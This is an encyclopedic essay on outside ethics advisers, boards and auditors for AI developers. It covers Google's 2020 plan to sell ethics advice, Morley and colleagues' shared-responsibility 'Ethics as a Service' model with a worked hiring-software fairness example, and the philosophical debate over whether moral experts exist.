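# External ethics review services for AI developers and their credibility

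## What is an external ethics review service?

An external ethics review service gives a company ongoing outside advice on, or review of, the ethics of the AI it designs, builds or deploys. The company is the developer, and the outside person, board or firm is the reviewer. Reviewers range from individual philosophers on contract to large accounting firms, and their work ranges from an afternoon's conversation to a formal inspection.

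Suppose five people plan to sell software that ranks job applicants. They have a pitch and a file of old hiring records, but no product yet. Two outside ethics advisers meet them and ask who might benefit from the software, counting applicants and the wider public as well as employers. They also ask whether the old records are suitable for training it, whether anyone has looked for bias in them, how a rejected applicant could complain, and who would deal with the complaint. The founders can answer some of these questions. They leave with a list of the rest, and the advisers see them again when a prototype exists. These questions paraphrase ones that the independent ethics board of the Digital Catapult, a British public innovation centre, wrote for real start-ups. *Ethics as a Service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) reprints the originals.

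The advisers come back because the ethical questions change as the work goes on. Morley and colleagues divide the work into three stages. Validation is about whether this is the right system to build, verification is about whether the team is building it the right way, and evaluation is about whether it still works the right way once people use it. A reviewer consulted once, at the start, can help only with validation.

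### Advice, project review, audit and certification

A client may buy any of four services from a reviewer, and they are easy to confuse. One is advice, which the imaginary start-up got. The adviser raises questions and suggests answers, the developer decides, and nobody issues a verdict.

In a project review, the reviewer examines one product and writes down its risks and how to address them. Google commissioned BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit that carries out human rights assessments, to review Celebrity Recognition, a tool that lets media companies find famous faces in their film archives. According to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), BSR warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance. It recommended a narrow written definition of "celebrity", access for vetted customers only, a way for celebrities to opt out and a route for complaints,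 and the product team adopted these. This is Google's own account, but outsiders can check some details, such as whether an opt-out exists. A single review like this becomes part of a continuing service if the reviewer returns for the next version.

An audit is a check against stated criteria that ends in a finding. Before an auditor can find that a lending algorithm treats two groups equally, somebody has to decide what equal treatment means and how large a gap counts as failure. An adviser can start work without such criteria. Morley and colleagues report that by 2021 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, was developing an auditing framework for AI, and the accounting firm PwC had made ethical audit part of its scheme for responsible AI. They also point out that outside auditors tend to test particular parts of a system rather than the whole, and typically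 arrive after it is in use. An audit may therefore identify a problem only after it has caused harm.

Certification goes one step beyond audit. The certifier tells third parties, such as customers or regulators, that a system has met a standard, and they may rely on that statement without seeing the evidence. Ethics is hard to certify in this way. Frey (2020), writing as a director at Google's cloud-computing division, said in *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* that certifying a product as perfect is "an unreachable goal". Morley and colleagues give a reason when they compare fairness to speed. One car can be faster than another, but no car is simply fast, and one algorithm can be fairer than another without being fair in absolute terms. A certifier can therefore attest only that a system reached a named threshold on a named measure, not that the product is ethical.

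The differences matter most when a company describes its reviewer publicly. A developer that has bought three hours of advice can truthfully say it worked with outside ethicists, and few readers will realise that nobody checked its work.

A committee of a company's own staff does not count as an external ethics review service, because its members work for the developer whose products they judge. Google Cloud had two such committees, which Fortune (2022) describes as made up of engineers, managers and social scientists.

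### Who supplies the service, and who pays

In commercial versions, such as those run by consultancies, the developer is the client and pays for the service. PwC's *AI offerings on Google Cloud*, on the firm's website in 2026, includes guidance on AI governance in the same package as help with adopting Google's AI, so the client gets both from one supplier.

Boards of outsiders are harder to classify as internal or external. In 2026, Kathy Pham, a computer scientist on the Harvard faculty, listed on her website a board seat at the Office of Ethical and Humane Use, which is part of the software company Salesforce. Pham comes from outside the company.

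Universities take part largely through individuals like her. An earlier example is the philosopher Shannon Vallor. According to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*, she started in July 2018 as a consulting AI ethicist to Google Cloud, helping it set up its review processes, and that December became a visiting researcher on Google's Responsible Innovation team. She went from outside adviser to something close to a colleague in five months, which suggests that "external" is often a matter of degree.

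Cloud companies, which rent out computing power and AI software, can offer ethics advice to their existing customers. Google Cloud mostly offers training. Its one-hour online course, *Responsible AI*, had 32,868 people enrolled in March 2026. The course comes with a subscription to the teaching site Coursera, which the learner or the learner's employer pays for. This is a very limited form of advice, because nobody from Google looks at the learner's product.

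Public bodies can bear the cost themselves. In 2021 the Digital Catapult was testing a combined framework, consultation and ethics board approach with the start-ups it worked with. Morley and colleagues left open, however, whether board members should be paid for their time, since pay might give them a conflict of interest.

### The gap between principles and practice

These services respond to engineers' lack of guidance on applying ethical principles for AI, a problem that was clear by 2020. Companies, governments, professional bodies and research groups had been writing lists of such principles, and an inventory kept by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch held more than 160 of them.

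The lists vary in wording, but Morley and colleagues, following earlier work by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others, sum them up in five principles. Four come from medical ethics. Beneficence means doing good by promoting well-being, preserving dignity and sustaining the planet. Non-maleficence means not doing harm, and covers privacy, security and caution about what a system should be able to do. Autonomy is people's power to decide, including whether to hand a decision to a machine. Justice means spreading prosperity and preserving solidarity. The fifth principle, explicability, is particular to AI and requires that people can understand how a system works and that somebody answers for what it does.

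Hardly anyone objects to these principles, but they are hard to apply when a team has to build something. For example, justice could mean that software for ranking job applicants should shortlist men and women at the same rate, or that it should make mistakes about them equally often. If the two groups differ in the hiring records, the software usually cannot do both, and "be just" is too vague to determine which to prefer. Principles can also conflict with each other. Google gives an example from its own work: a company that wants to protect privacy should collect little personal data, but it may need that data to find out whether its product treats some groups worse than others. Two years after Google published its principles, Frey wrote that they rarely gave direct answers about how to build products.

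Morley and colleagues do not think this makes principles worthless. They compare them to a constitution, which nobody expects to contain the rules for medical appliances. On this view, principles need more specific guidance to accompany them. Researchers tried to supply it with translational tools, which are checklists, methods and software meant to turn a principle into a design step. An earlier survey by the same group found most of these tools hard to use and little evidence that any made AI systems easier to govern. Some could detect bias in a dataset but offered little help in correcting it. Almost all were either so flexible that developers could make them fit whatever they had already built, or so strict that they ignored where the system would operate. A rule strict enough to constrain developers in a hospital, for example, may make no sense in a school, where the problems are different.

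A human reviewer is appealing because they can look at one system in one setting and exercise judgement, which no list can do. Frey came to much the same view while working inside a company. Like almost everyone she knew in the field, she had tried to draw up a decision tree that sorted projects into acceptable and unacceptable. She concluded that it was impossible because the answer depends on the combination of technology, data, use and place. This is a good argument for using judgement, but a weaker one for seeking it outside the company, since an employee can exercise it too.

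The case for an outsider rests more on distrust. Ethics washing is advertising a commitment to ethics without acting in line with it. Suspicion of it was already common when the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019) reported that some sceptics saw the industry's ethics committees, job titles and research projects as window dressing. Morley and colleagues name a possible motive beyond reputation, which is that companies that appear to regulate themselves may delay legislation. A related fault is ethics shopping, in which a developer picks, from the many principles and tools on offer, the ones its product already satisfies. With 160 lists to choose from, this takes little effort, and the developer need not say anything false, because its product does meet the standard it chose. An outside reviewer who selects the standard prevents this, though a developer free to choose its reviewer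 can shop for reviewers instead.

The gap has not closed since. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) still describe toolkits as too general or too rigid, and treat ethics washing as the use of ethics as a reputational asset when it should be a binding constraint. They also found that the vocabulary has changed. Of 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website up to July 2025, only 16 contained the word "ethics" or a closely related word. In 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. Word counts don't measure how a company behaves, and much of what OpenAI calls safety may be what others would call ethics. But because of this change in vocabulary, people looking for ethics review services will find many of them under other names, such as "responsible AI" or "AI governance".

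### Google's plan to sell ethics advice

The phrase "ethics as a service" comes from WIRED's *Google Offers to Help Others With the Tricky Ethics of AI* (2020), which broke the news on 28 August that Google's cloud division planned to help other companies with AI ethics. The reporter, Tom Simonite, thought the venture might inspire a new buzzword, "EaaS", modelled on "software as a service", the industry's term for programs that customers rent over the internet. Google would begin with advice on tasks such as spotting racial bias in image-recognition software or drafting ethical guidelines. Later it might audit customers' systems and charge for its advice. Frey, who described the plan to the magazine, said her team was still working out how to advise customers without dictating their choices or taking on responsibility for them.

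Reactions were scornful. The Next Web's *Google says it's going to sell ethics advice to AI companies* (2020) listed Google's own scandals, likened the scheme to a protection racket, and argued that Google was really selling someone to blame, since a client whose algorithm turned out to be biased could point to Google's check. Biometric Update's *AI regrets, Google has had a few* made a similar point with the phrase "legal fig leaf", and noted that Google had broken up its own outside advisory panel in 2019 within weeks of appointing it. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Offers to Help Others With the Tricky Ethics of AI* records a calmer objection from Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the centre. He said that companies have a legal duty to make money, which can be compatible with ethics but may push some decisions in a less ethical direction.

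The blame argument is complicated by the fact that Google would have a strong reason to check carefully if responsibility really passed to it. The worse outcome, which Frey's remark left open, is that the client feels protected but the adviser has accepted no responsibility. Green's objection applies to any for-profit reviewer, but especially to a cloud company, which is also selling the client the AI under discussion and earns less if the client decides not to use it.

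Judging by the public record, Google never launched the paid audits. By the end of 2020 it had demonstrated its free tools in workshops for seven healthcare, banking and education clients in the United States and Britain, and it planned to offer the training to its business partners at no cost. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) covers the in-house committees at length but lists no ethics service for customers. WIRED had used lending as an example of what Google might audit, but the cloud division stopped developing custom AI for judging creditworthiness until it could reduce the risk of discrimination.

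Google Cloud eventually launched AI consulting in June 2023, to help clients use generative AI, according to Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Launches Consulting Services to Help Clients Use AI*. *New services to help enterprises adopt AI from Google Cloud Consulting* (Moore, 2025) announced three more services: AI-powered search inside a company, moving work onto Google's own chips, and running Oracle databases on Google's cloud. None of them concerns ethics. The closest remaining offer to the 2020 plan is the one-hour course, which includes a module teaching clients to set up and run their own ethics reviews. Frey later became a consultant and, according to the episode notes on GetPodcast, helped Common Sense Media, an American organisation concerned with children and media, develop a system for assessing the risks of AI models. In 2021, Morley and colleagues used the same phrase for a model in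 which an outside board and the developer share responsibility for the ethics of a system.

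## How should responsibility be split between reviewer and developer?

Morley and colleagues consider what goes wrong when a developer handles the ethics of its product alone and when an outsider does everything, then divide the work to avoid both sets of faults. They had a stake in the answer. One of them, Luciano Floridi, chaired the Digital Catapult's ethics board, three others worked for the centre, and it paid for part of the lead author's research. They disclose these ties. They also distance their model from Google's plan to audit its customers, a plan they call technocratic.

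### Why neither side should do all the work

Morley and colleagues start from the complaint that translational tools are either too flexible or too strict. With a flexible tool, a team whose software does badly on one measure of bias can report another. Similarly, a developer using a tool that explains a system's decisions can pick an explanation that hides a pattern of injustice. Morley and colleagues add that researchers have seldom tested the tools, so nobody may know whether products that meet a tool's standard treat people better.

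Besides the setting, strict tools overlook that views of what fairness requires may differ between Europe and Asia and that they shift over time. Fixed rules also suit a product that doesn't change after its makers release it, but customers use AI systems in ways the makers never planned.

Even a suitably strict tool may only diagnose problems. If it shows that hiring software rejects more women than men, the team must still decide whether to change the data, the software or the job description. If the cause lies in employers' habits, changing the software will not remove it. Teams also tend to treat a tool as a one-off test. They can include ethical considerations in the business case but lose them during coding, before launch, and passing a test may make them less watchful than if they had never taken one.

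The proposed remedy is to standardize the procedure but let its application vary. A company would agree on principles with the people its products affect, revisit them perhaps once a year, and use them to justify every design decision. It would always follow the same steps to turn the principles into technical standards, though the standards would differ from product to product. It would also arrange oversight at the validation, verification and evaluation stages.

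A company that runs this procedure alone can still manipulate it. Morley and colleagues think outside audits are necessary but insufficient. Audits come late and cover only parts of a system, and laws on trade secrets or personal data may keep auditors out. Software teams work in quick rounds and often keep few records for auditors to check. Auditors may also lack the skill or computing power to test a large system, and some harms build up too slowly to measure easily. Employees who leave ethics to outsiders may stop exercising judgement themselves.

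Most of these objections concern access and timing. Several would not apply to a regulator with a legal right to inspect products before launch, so they are stronger objections to the voluntary audits on offer in 2021 than to outside audits in general.

### The cloud analogy

The paper explains its compromise by analogy with cloud computing, which firms sell in three forms. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program and the provider runs everything behind it. The customer can change little and may find it hard to leave. With infrastructure as a service, the provider rents out servers, storage and networks, and the customer controls whatever runs on them. Platform as a service lies in between. The provider maintains the operating systems and storage, and the customer builds its own applications on top.

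In the ethical version that Morley and colleagues describe, an outside board maintains the common base and the developer builds on it.

| Task | Developer alone (like infrastructure as a service) | Ethics as a Service (like platform as a service) | Outsider in charge (like software as a service) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the principles | Developer | Board, in discussion with affected people | Outsider |
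| Define them for the product | Developer | Developer, by a process the board sets | Outsider |
| Choose the tools | Developer | Developer, from a list the board has approved | Outsider |
| Review the product at the three stages | Developer | Developer | Outsider |
| Document decisions | Not assigned | Developer, in public | Not assigned |
| Audit | Developer | Board | Outsider |

The paper presents the two outer columns as the situation in 2021 and the middle one as new. Its description of the middle one is not quite consistent. The text seems to give the job of defining each principle in context to the board, and then to the employees as well. In the chart, which the table follows, the board designs the process and the employees define the principles. The difference matters because whoever decides what "fair" means for a piece of hiring software has largely decided whether it will pass.

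The board audits the company's whole conduct as well as the finished product. It asks whether the company is genuinely committed to ethics, whether its employees follow the process, and whether the result is justifiable. Because AI systems may keep learning after launch, Morley and colleagues want continuous checks on how they work and whom they affect, in addition to audits of their code.

To do this, the board needs access to the company's documents, data and code. In the paper, "independent" means that no member is an employee, but members are close enough to the company to see this material, under non-disclosure agreements if necessary. This deals with an outside auditor's main handicap, which is lack of access. However, a member who has signed such an agreement may be unable to tell the public what the code does, which leaves outsiders relying on the record that the company publishes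 about itself.

The analogy is helpful for remembering who does what, but it doesn't extend to enforcement. An application won't run unless it meets a cloud platform's technical requirements, whereas a product will run even if its makers skipped the board's process, so somebody has to notice and object.

### The philosophy behind the model

Floridi distinguishes between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics can help shape the law, or justify breaking it, as when Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics concerns what one ought to do beyond following existing law. Ethics as a Service is a form of soft ethics, since the board's code adds to what employment and data-protection law already requires. A developer can therefore ignore the code without breaking any law.

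The emphasis on procedure comes from computer science and law. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) use "procedural regularity" to mean that decisions follow an announced set of rules, applied consistently in each case. They were writing about automated decisions, such as the lottery the US State Department uses to allot some visas. Even if an agency publishes its rule, an applicant may wonder whether it used that rule in her case. The paper describes cryptographic methods that an agency could use to commit to a rule beforehand and later prove that it followed the rule, without revealing private data.

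Morley and colleagues apply the idea to the design team's decisions instead of the software's. This makes sense, since a team that announces its steps in advance has less room to invent a justification afterwards. But it loses the strongest part of the original proposal, the cryptographic proof. No such proof can show that the team considered job applicants' interests in good faith, so the board has to infer this from documents and conversations.

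A regular procedure also needs acceptable reasons, and public reason, an idea from political philosophy, offers a test for them. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns (2017) explains the idea with a bank whose software turns down a loan applicant. The bank owes her a justification, but they may disagree about what counts as a good one. If only the bank's standards count, accountability becomes a formality, but if only hers count, a customer with unusual beliefs could reject even the most accurate and responsible system. Public reason requires the bank to argue from principles that all reasonable people could accept, such as equality of opportunity. By the same requirement, a state may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

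Binns admits that philosophers disagree about which principles belong on the shared list, and that private companies may face looser demands than governments. But he argues that companies should do more than obey the law, even if democratic laws already embody public reason, because legislators can't foresee how every system will develop, and having to justify a particular system may reveal a likely breach of the law.

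One person can apply public reason alone, by imagining what others could accept. Discourse ethics, developed by the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, requires an actual conversation, on the view that people establish moral norms through open discussion. Morley and colleagues therefore want the board to draw up its code with the people, businesses and representatives of the environment that the company's systems may affect, and to give them real influence over the design. The Digital Catapult's framework, which they present as an application of discourse ethics, is more modest. Affected people were consulted when its principles were interpreted, but the discussion about each product consists of questions for the development team, who can answer them without talking to the people the product affects, such as job applicants.

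The reason for sharing the work comes from Floridi's (2012) argument in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* that many small actions, each too slight to matter morally, can add up to something good or bad. One of his examples is a British bank that gave Oxfam 25p for every £100 customers spent on a particular credit card, along with small sums for each new account. Each customer's spending made little difference, but the cards raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Harm can arise in the same way. For example, good job applicants may never get an interview because an engineer picked the most convenient dataset, a manager shortened a test, and a customer set a high cut-off.

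A well-designed arrangement would combine the small good actions and isolate the bad ones before they accumulate. Background conditions such as trust and transparency help with this. Floridi calls them "infraethics", and Morley and colleagues make the board responsible for supplying them. They expect shared responsibility to isolate attempts at ethics washing, but say little about how. Sharing responsibility could also make ethics washing easier, since a company with poor ethical practices looks more respectable when it has a board.

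### A CV-screening tool at each stage

Suppose that the five founders who plan to sell software for ranking job applicants now have a board of this kind. At validation, the board brings a code that it developed with applicants, recruiters and employers, and that includes justice as a principle. The founders must write down what justice means for their product, who could lose by it and how customers might misuse it. They had planned to train the software on past hiring decisions, but while writing the definition they realise that it would repeat past managers' prejudices, and would do so more closely the better it worked. They decide to predict whether a CV shows the skills the job requires, and to forbid customers from rejecting anyone automatically. They could also have dropped the idea with little loss at this stage.

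At the verification stage, the founders have a prototype to test. Recruiters read 400 old CVs, half from men and half from women, and judge 100 of the men and 50 of the women suitable. The founders then choose a bias-measuring program from the board's approved list. The program shows that their software has the same error rates for men and women, shortlisting 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones in each group. But the software shortlists 90 men (80 suitable and 10 unsuitable) and 55 women (40 suitable and 15 unsuitable).

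To shortlist 90 women as well, the software would have to add 35. Only 10 suitable women remain, so the recruiters would have judged at least 25 of those added unsuitable. The software would then wrongly shortlist at least 40 of the 150 unsuitable women, or about 27%, against 10% of the unsuitable men. The program can calculate both gaps, but the founders have to choose which to accept. They decide to keep the error rates equal, and they publish the decision with the reasons, the date and the names of those who made it.

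A rejected applicant now has something specific to dispute. She might argue that the recruiters undervalued women's CVs, so equal error rates only reproduce their mistake. If the founders had worked alone, they could have published the flattering measure and left out the other. An outsider with one rule for all hiring software might have imposed equal shortlisting without checking how the recruiters had judged the CVs.

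Evaluation begins once employers use the product. After a year, one customer has set the cut-off so high that hardly anyone with a career break gets through. The founders have also retrained the software on its own shortlists, so its training data now includes its early mistakes. The board reads the published record, tests the current version, looks at who got interviews, and finds that the software treats women worse than it did at launch. The board tells the founders to withdraw the product until they fix it. They reply that their customers are happy and keep selling it.

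### Who checks the board, and who can stop the product?

Morley and colleagues say that the board's process must include ways to shut down a system that breaches the principles and to repair the damage, but they list as an open question who should be responsible for deciding to stop development of a harmful system. They take encouragement from research ethics, where law, policy and discussion work together. But a research ethics committee can generally refuse permission for a study, whereas their model does not settle whether the board could stop a system's development.

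The gap also affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. Floridi (2016) argues in *Faultless responsibility* that dividing up the tasks does not divide the blame. In his view, everyone whose actions helped cause a bad outcome is fully responsible for it by default, whatever they intended, though some may show that they deserve less blame or none.

Two Dutch court cases show how much responsibility can depend on who could easily have ended a violation. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast. In a 1948 case where a third cyclist had joined a pair, the Supreme Court held all three fully responsible because any of them could easily have ended the offence. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had moored beside three others where the limit was three. The court held only the fourth responsible because the others could not have moved as easily.

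A review board that can halt a launch shares responsibility for harm it could have prevented. A board that can only advise can fairly refuse most of the blame, because it had no good way to prevent the harm, and it therefore offers the developer little protection. It might still resign or speak out, unless a non-disclosure agreement forbids it to say why. Binns defines accountability as a duty to justify one's conduct to someone, with the possibility of a sanction if they find the justification inadequate. An advisory board may find the developer's justification inadequate, but no sanction follows.

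Having the board audit a process it designed creates a further difficulty. If the bias program on its approved list was a poor one, an honest audit would expose the board's own mistake. Morley and colleagues see the danger, and ask whether a separate group should do the auditing so that the board is not tempted to exaggerate its success. Mökander (2023), a co-author of the 2021 model, gives a reason to separate the roles in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, where he names operational independence between auditor and audited as one of three ideas behind the promise of such audits. He means independence from the company, but the same reasoning applies to a board that helped design what it is checking. AstraZeneca, the drug company whose audit he studied, funded the research. A second body would cost more, and a start-up would struggle with the expense sooner than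 a large firm.

The developer's share of the work also has problems, because the model relies on employees to interpret the principles and to speak up. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 people who work with AI and interviewed six. Of the survey respondents, 91% thought ethical design very important, but fewer than two-thirds were confident they knew whom to approach with a concern. Only 13% thought a company's executives should bear some of the responsibility. Asked which principles their companies claimed to follow, 41% named privacy and security, and 7% named autonomy and solidarity. The sample was small and recruited through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that many teams would start with a narrow idea of what they were supposed to define and would need more from a board than a list of approved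 tools.

Morley and colleagues also ask how to choose the board's members and how the arrangement should differ between a start-up and a large company, or between industries. They suggest matching the amount of oversight to the risk, so that a low-risk product doesn't bear the cost of continuous audits, but they leave the levels to be settled by experiment. In the preprint, they wrote that sharing responsibility "will" in theory overcome many of the limitations of existing approaches, and they softened this to "may" in the published version. In both versions, they add that nobody yet knows whether it works in practice. The survey examined the model's assumptions about employees but did not test the model itself.

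Even if a separate auditor had the power to stop a product, there would be a harder problem, which is that a developer can follow a fair procedure and still produce something unjust. Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not guarantee that the rules are good policy. Floridi makes a similar point about infraethics, which he compares to pipes that can improve the flow of water but not its quality. He observes that a society of Nazi fanatics could have high levels of trust and transparency.

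The best defence of a procedural approach is that people disagree about outcomes. If nobody can prove that equal error rates are fairer than equal shortlisting, an open decision with published reasons is better than a hidden one, and critics can challenge it. This defence depends on the quality of the discussion, and is weak if no applicant took part. Morley and colleagues also require their board to judge whether the product is ethically justifiable, but the board applies the principles as the developer defined them for that product. If the founders define justice badly, their software can pass. To catch the error, the board must use its own ethical judgement to decide that the definition is wrong.

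## Can an outsider have ethical expertise to sell?

A developer that pays for a board's ethical judgement is betting that this judgement is better than its own, but it isn't obvious what the developer is buying. Suppose the founders of the hiring-software company ask a reviewer whether to choose equal error rates or equal shortlisting. She might tell them which is right. She might work out what each choice assumes and whom it would harm, and leave the decision to them. Or she might speak for job applicants and say what they would accept. A reviewer could be good at one of these tasks and have no standing to do another.

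### The dispute over moral experts

In the mid-twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their training qualified them to give moral advice. A. J. Ayer thought that moral judgements express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, and C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972) attacks this view and answers Gilbert Ryle's argument that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so that an honest man is not an expert at anything. Singer replies that honesty is simple only until it conflicts with something else. Someone overpaid by a rich man may care about doing right and still not know whether to tell him or give the money to famine relief.

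Singer uses the example of eating meat to show what settling such questions involves. A person needs facts about animals' capacity to suffer, farming methods, human health and the food supply. They must then decide which facts matter, combine them with a moral position, and watch for bias, since someone who likes meat has a motive to find eating it permissible. Singer concludes that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time, can be expected to reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage.

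Much of this is also available to people who are not philosophers. The founders know more about their own software than any philosopher does, and they could give an employee time to think. An outsider has a clearer advantage on bias because the founders want to sell the product. However, a reviewer they pay may want to please them.

Singer (2015), in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, went back to Broad's essay and found it less dismissive than the lines he had quoted. Broad also thought philosophers should clear up confusions in people's moral beliefs and check whether the beliefs are consistent. Singer points out that this can have practical consequences. Most people think it wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn someone who declines to spend a similar sum on saving a child's life abroad. Singer argues that these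 beliefs conflict, but he accepts that a person could remove the conflict by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown.

David Archard makes the best-known case against moral experts in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011). He rejects the usual arguments that disagreement among philosophers, or the lack of a clear way to identify experts, rules out expertise. He argues instead that moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know and use. He allows that philosophers may be uniquely able to develop a full set of moral judgements from it, but he thinks respect for autonomy and democracy should make them unwilling to have others defer to them.

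Gordon's *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!* (2014) rejects the argument from common sense. One problem with the argument is that people can share a starting point and still differ in how well they work out what follows from it, as people who all know the rules of chess differ in how well they play. *Beyond All-or-Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise* challenges the popular compromise that philosophers understand moral problems better than other people but are no better at judging what is right. It argues that if philosophers understand the problems better, they should also judge them better, other things being equal. That seems correct, but other things may not be equal. For example, a philosopher may understand every theory of fairness but start from values that few applicants share.

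### What survives disagreement

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, makes the distinction more exact using the logical terms "valid" and "sound". An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. A strong moral expert knows the correct moral position and can reason soundly from it and the relevant facts to conclusions that matter in practice. A weak moral expert knows several positions that might be correct and can say what validly follows from each.

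An ethics reviewer might argue that hiring software should make mistakes about men and women equally often, that the founders' software does not, and that they should therefore change it. Somebody who cares only about equal shortlists can reject the first premise and still see that the conclusion follows. People who disagree about values can therefore check a weak expert's work together, but not a strong expert's claim to have the right premise. Philosophers with the same information still disagree widely, and Mintz-Woo sees no generally reliable way to find out which group is right more often.

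Archard could fairly reply that none of this shows that strong experts do not exist. But a developer has to pick one. If five eminent philosophers give conflicting answers and the developer cannot tell which is the strong expert, it may hire the one whose answer it likes.

A client can partly test an adviser's ethical expertise against its own later judgement. The philosopher David Enoch describes tending to support his country's wars when they break out and turning against them within weeks, while a colleague opposes them from the start. Enoch thinks he should defer to the colleague when the next war begins. The example is persuasive, but it may show only that the colleague keeps a cool head, because it measures success by what Enoch himself later believes. Founders about to launch a product may need a calm adviser more than a theory of justice. The test cannot reveal mistakes that the client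 never recognises.

There is some evidence for the weaker kind of expertise. Research that Mintz-Woo cites found that studying philosophy predicts stronger reasoning skills. Earlier studies could not establish whether the subject trains good reasoners or attracts them, but a client could benefit either way. However, other experiments found that philosophers have biases even on topics within their own field. Valid reasoning is also of little use without the relevant facts, so an expert on the ethics of medical research may have little to offer a company that sells hiring software.

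Weak expertise also lets a reviewer's own values influence her advice, because every design choice has countless implications and she has to decide which are worth mentioning. Mintz-Woo suggests that an adviser may argue for one position if others will put the opposing case, but should set out several when she is likely to be the only philosopher present. By that reasoning, a start-up's single consultant has a stronger duty to present rival views than a member of a varied board does.

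### Ethics consultation in hospitals

The closest established practice is clinical ethics consultation, in which consultants help patients, families and hospital staff with questions such as whether to stop life-sustaining treatment. It offers more evidence about expertise than about independence, because many consultants are also doctors, nurses, social workers or chaplains in the same organisation.

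The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional society, describes the consultant's job in a draft of the third edition of *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*. The consultant clarifies the ethical question, reads the medical records, talks to the people involved, identifies the acceptable options with reasons for each, and helps those people reach a decision. Most recommendations are about procedure, such as contacting the patient's daughter or assessing whether the patient can decide for herself. A consultant should advise against an unethical course, but ASBH urges caution about recommending a single option when several are acceptable.

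In one of ASBH's examples, a terminally ill patient wants to stop treatment, but her family presses her to continue. She agrees to wait for a while. The consultant may explain to the family why her values should count, but should not push her towards either choice.

Such modesty is practical in a hospital because staff usually know who has the final say. An informed patient who is capable of deciding may refuse treatment even if her family and doctors disagree. No job applicant has that authority over hiring software. Thousands of applicants have a stake in it, none can refuse it on behalf of the rest, and the founders who make the decisions also profit from the product. A reviewer who followed the hospital method and saw her job as helping the decision-maker decide would mostly be helping the developer.

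Since 2018, consultants in the United States have been able to earn a credential called Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified, or HEC-C. According to Baylor College of Medicine, candidates need a bachelor's degree and 400 hours of clinical ethics experience within four years, and must pass a 110-question exam. *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* traces the exam's content to a 2017 study of the consultant's role by the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH). An exam designed this way can test knowledge of accepted practice, but not whether that practice is right. *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* (Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues, 2019) explains that ASBH funds the commission that runs the programme but does not control its essential certification decisions. ASBH describes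 the credential modestly, saying on its *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* page that it affirms "basic competence".

Even a careful credential can mislead buyers who confuse it with another. Fox's *One Letter Apart* compares the HEC-C with the HCEC-C, which is offered by a private education company. The HCEC-C requires no initial practice hours, and the only assessments Fox could identify were open-book course exams. In August 2026, the HCEC-C's public directory listed one person, compared with 1,010 for the HEC-C, so few people could have been misled. But no licensing board regulates the use of either title, so hospitals have to look into the difference themselves.

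Critics doubt that the field has agreed on what it is certifying. Relias Media's *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* reports no clear consensus on how to assess competence or what education and experience demonstrate it. In the same article, a defender of the programme replies that most health professions began with imperfect standards and adjusted them. ASBH's *Code of Ethics* requires consultants to submit their work to peer review. However, BMJ's *Healthcare Ethics Consultants' Place in the World of Health Care 'Professionals'* (2016) criticises the code for leaving "professional" undefined and describing consultants' responsibilities only vaguely.

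Watson and Guidry-Grimes, who are ethics consultants themselves, defend the consultants in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*. They answer the objection that ethicists disagree by describing their own department, where one ethicist follows Kant, one is a pragmatist, one thinks moral judgement depends on the particulars of each case, and one refuses to commit to any approach. In the vast majority of cases, they say, all four agree on what to recommend. This suggests that members of a review board could agree in practice even if they held incompatible theories.

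A less flattering possibility is that consultants agree because they follow the same settled rules. *An Introduction: Thinking About Ethics After Morality*, a critique of the second edition of ASBH's competencies, argues that consultants simply apply the ethics that law and public policy have made dominant. It adds that only 60 of ASBH's roughly 1,600 members gave feedback on that edition. If four colleagues agree that a competent patient may refuse treatment, they may be agreeing about a settled rule. Both explanations can be partly true, since a settled rule may also be a good one. But reviewers of a new kind of AI product will have fewer such rules to draw on, so they will probably agree less often.

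Watson and Guidry-Grimes take the lack of a test more seriously. They discuss the philosopher Michael Cholbi's "credentials problem", which is that people who need a moral expert's help cannot tell whether that help is good. They say patients have similar trouble judging doctors, but concede that ethicists get worse feedback. A surgeon usually learns quickly when an operation has gone wrong, whereas an ethicist seldom learns whether different advice would have been better, and the parties may disagree about what "better" means. Satisfaction surveys and shorter hospital stays can both mislead, and Watson and Guidry-Grimes say that the certification exam tests only minimal knowledge. A reviewer of AI products faces the same problem, since clients may come back because the ethical advice was good or because it was easy to follow.

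### Who can speak for the people affected?

Even perfect moral expertise would not give someone the authority to represent others. A lawyer may know more about rent law than all the tenants in a building, but she doesn't speak for them unless they ask her to. Likewise, a research ethics committee gets its power to refuse a study from a law or an institution, not from its members' knowledge of morality. A developer can give a board power over the developer's own decisions, but it can't authorize the board to consent on behalf of job applicants, because the developer never had that authority.

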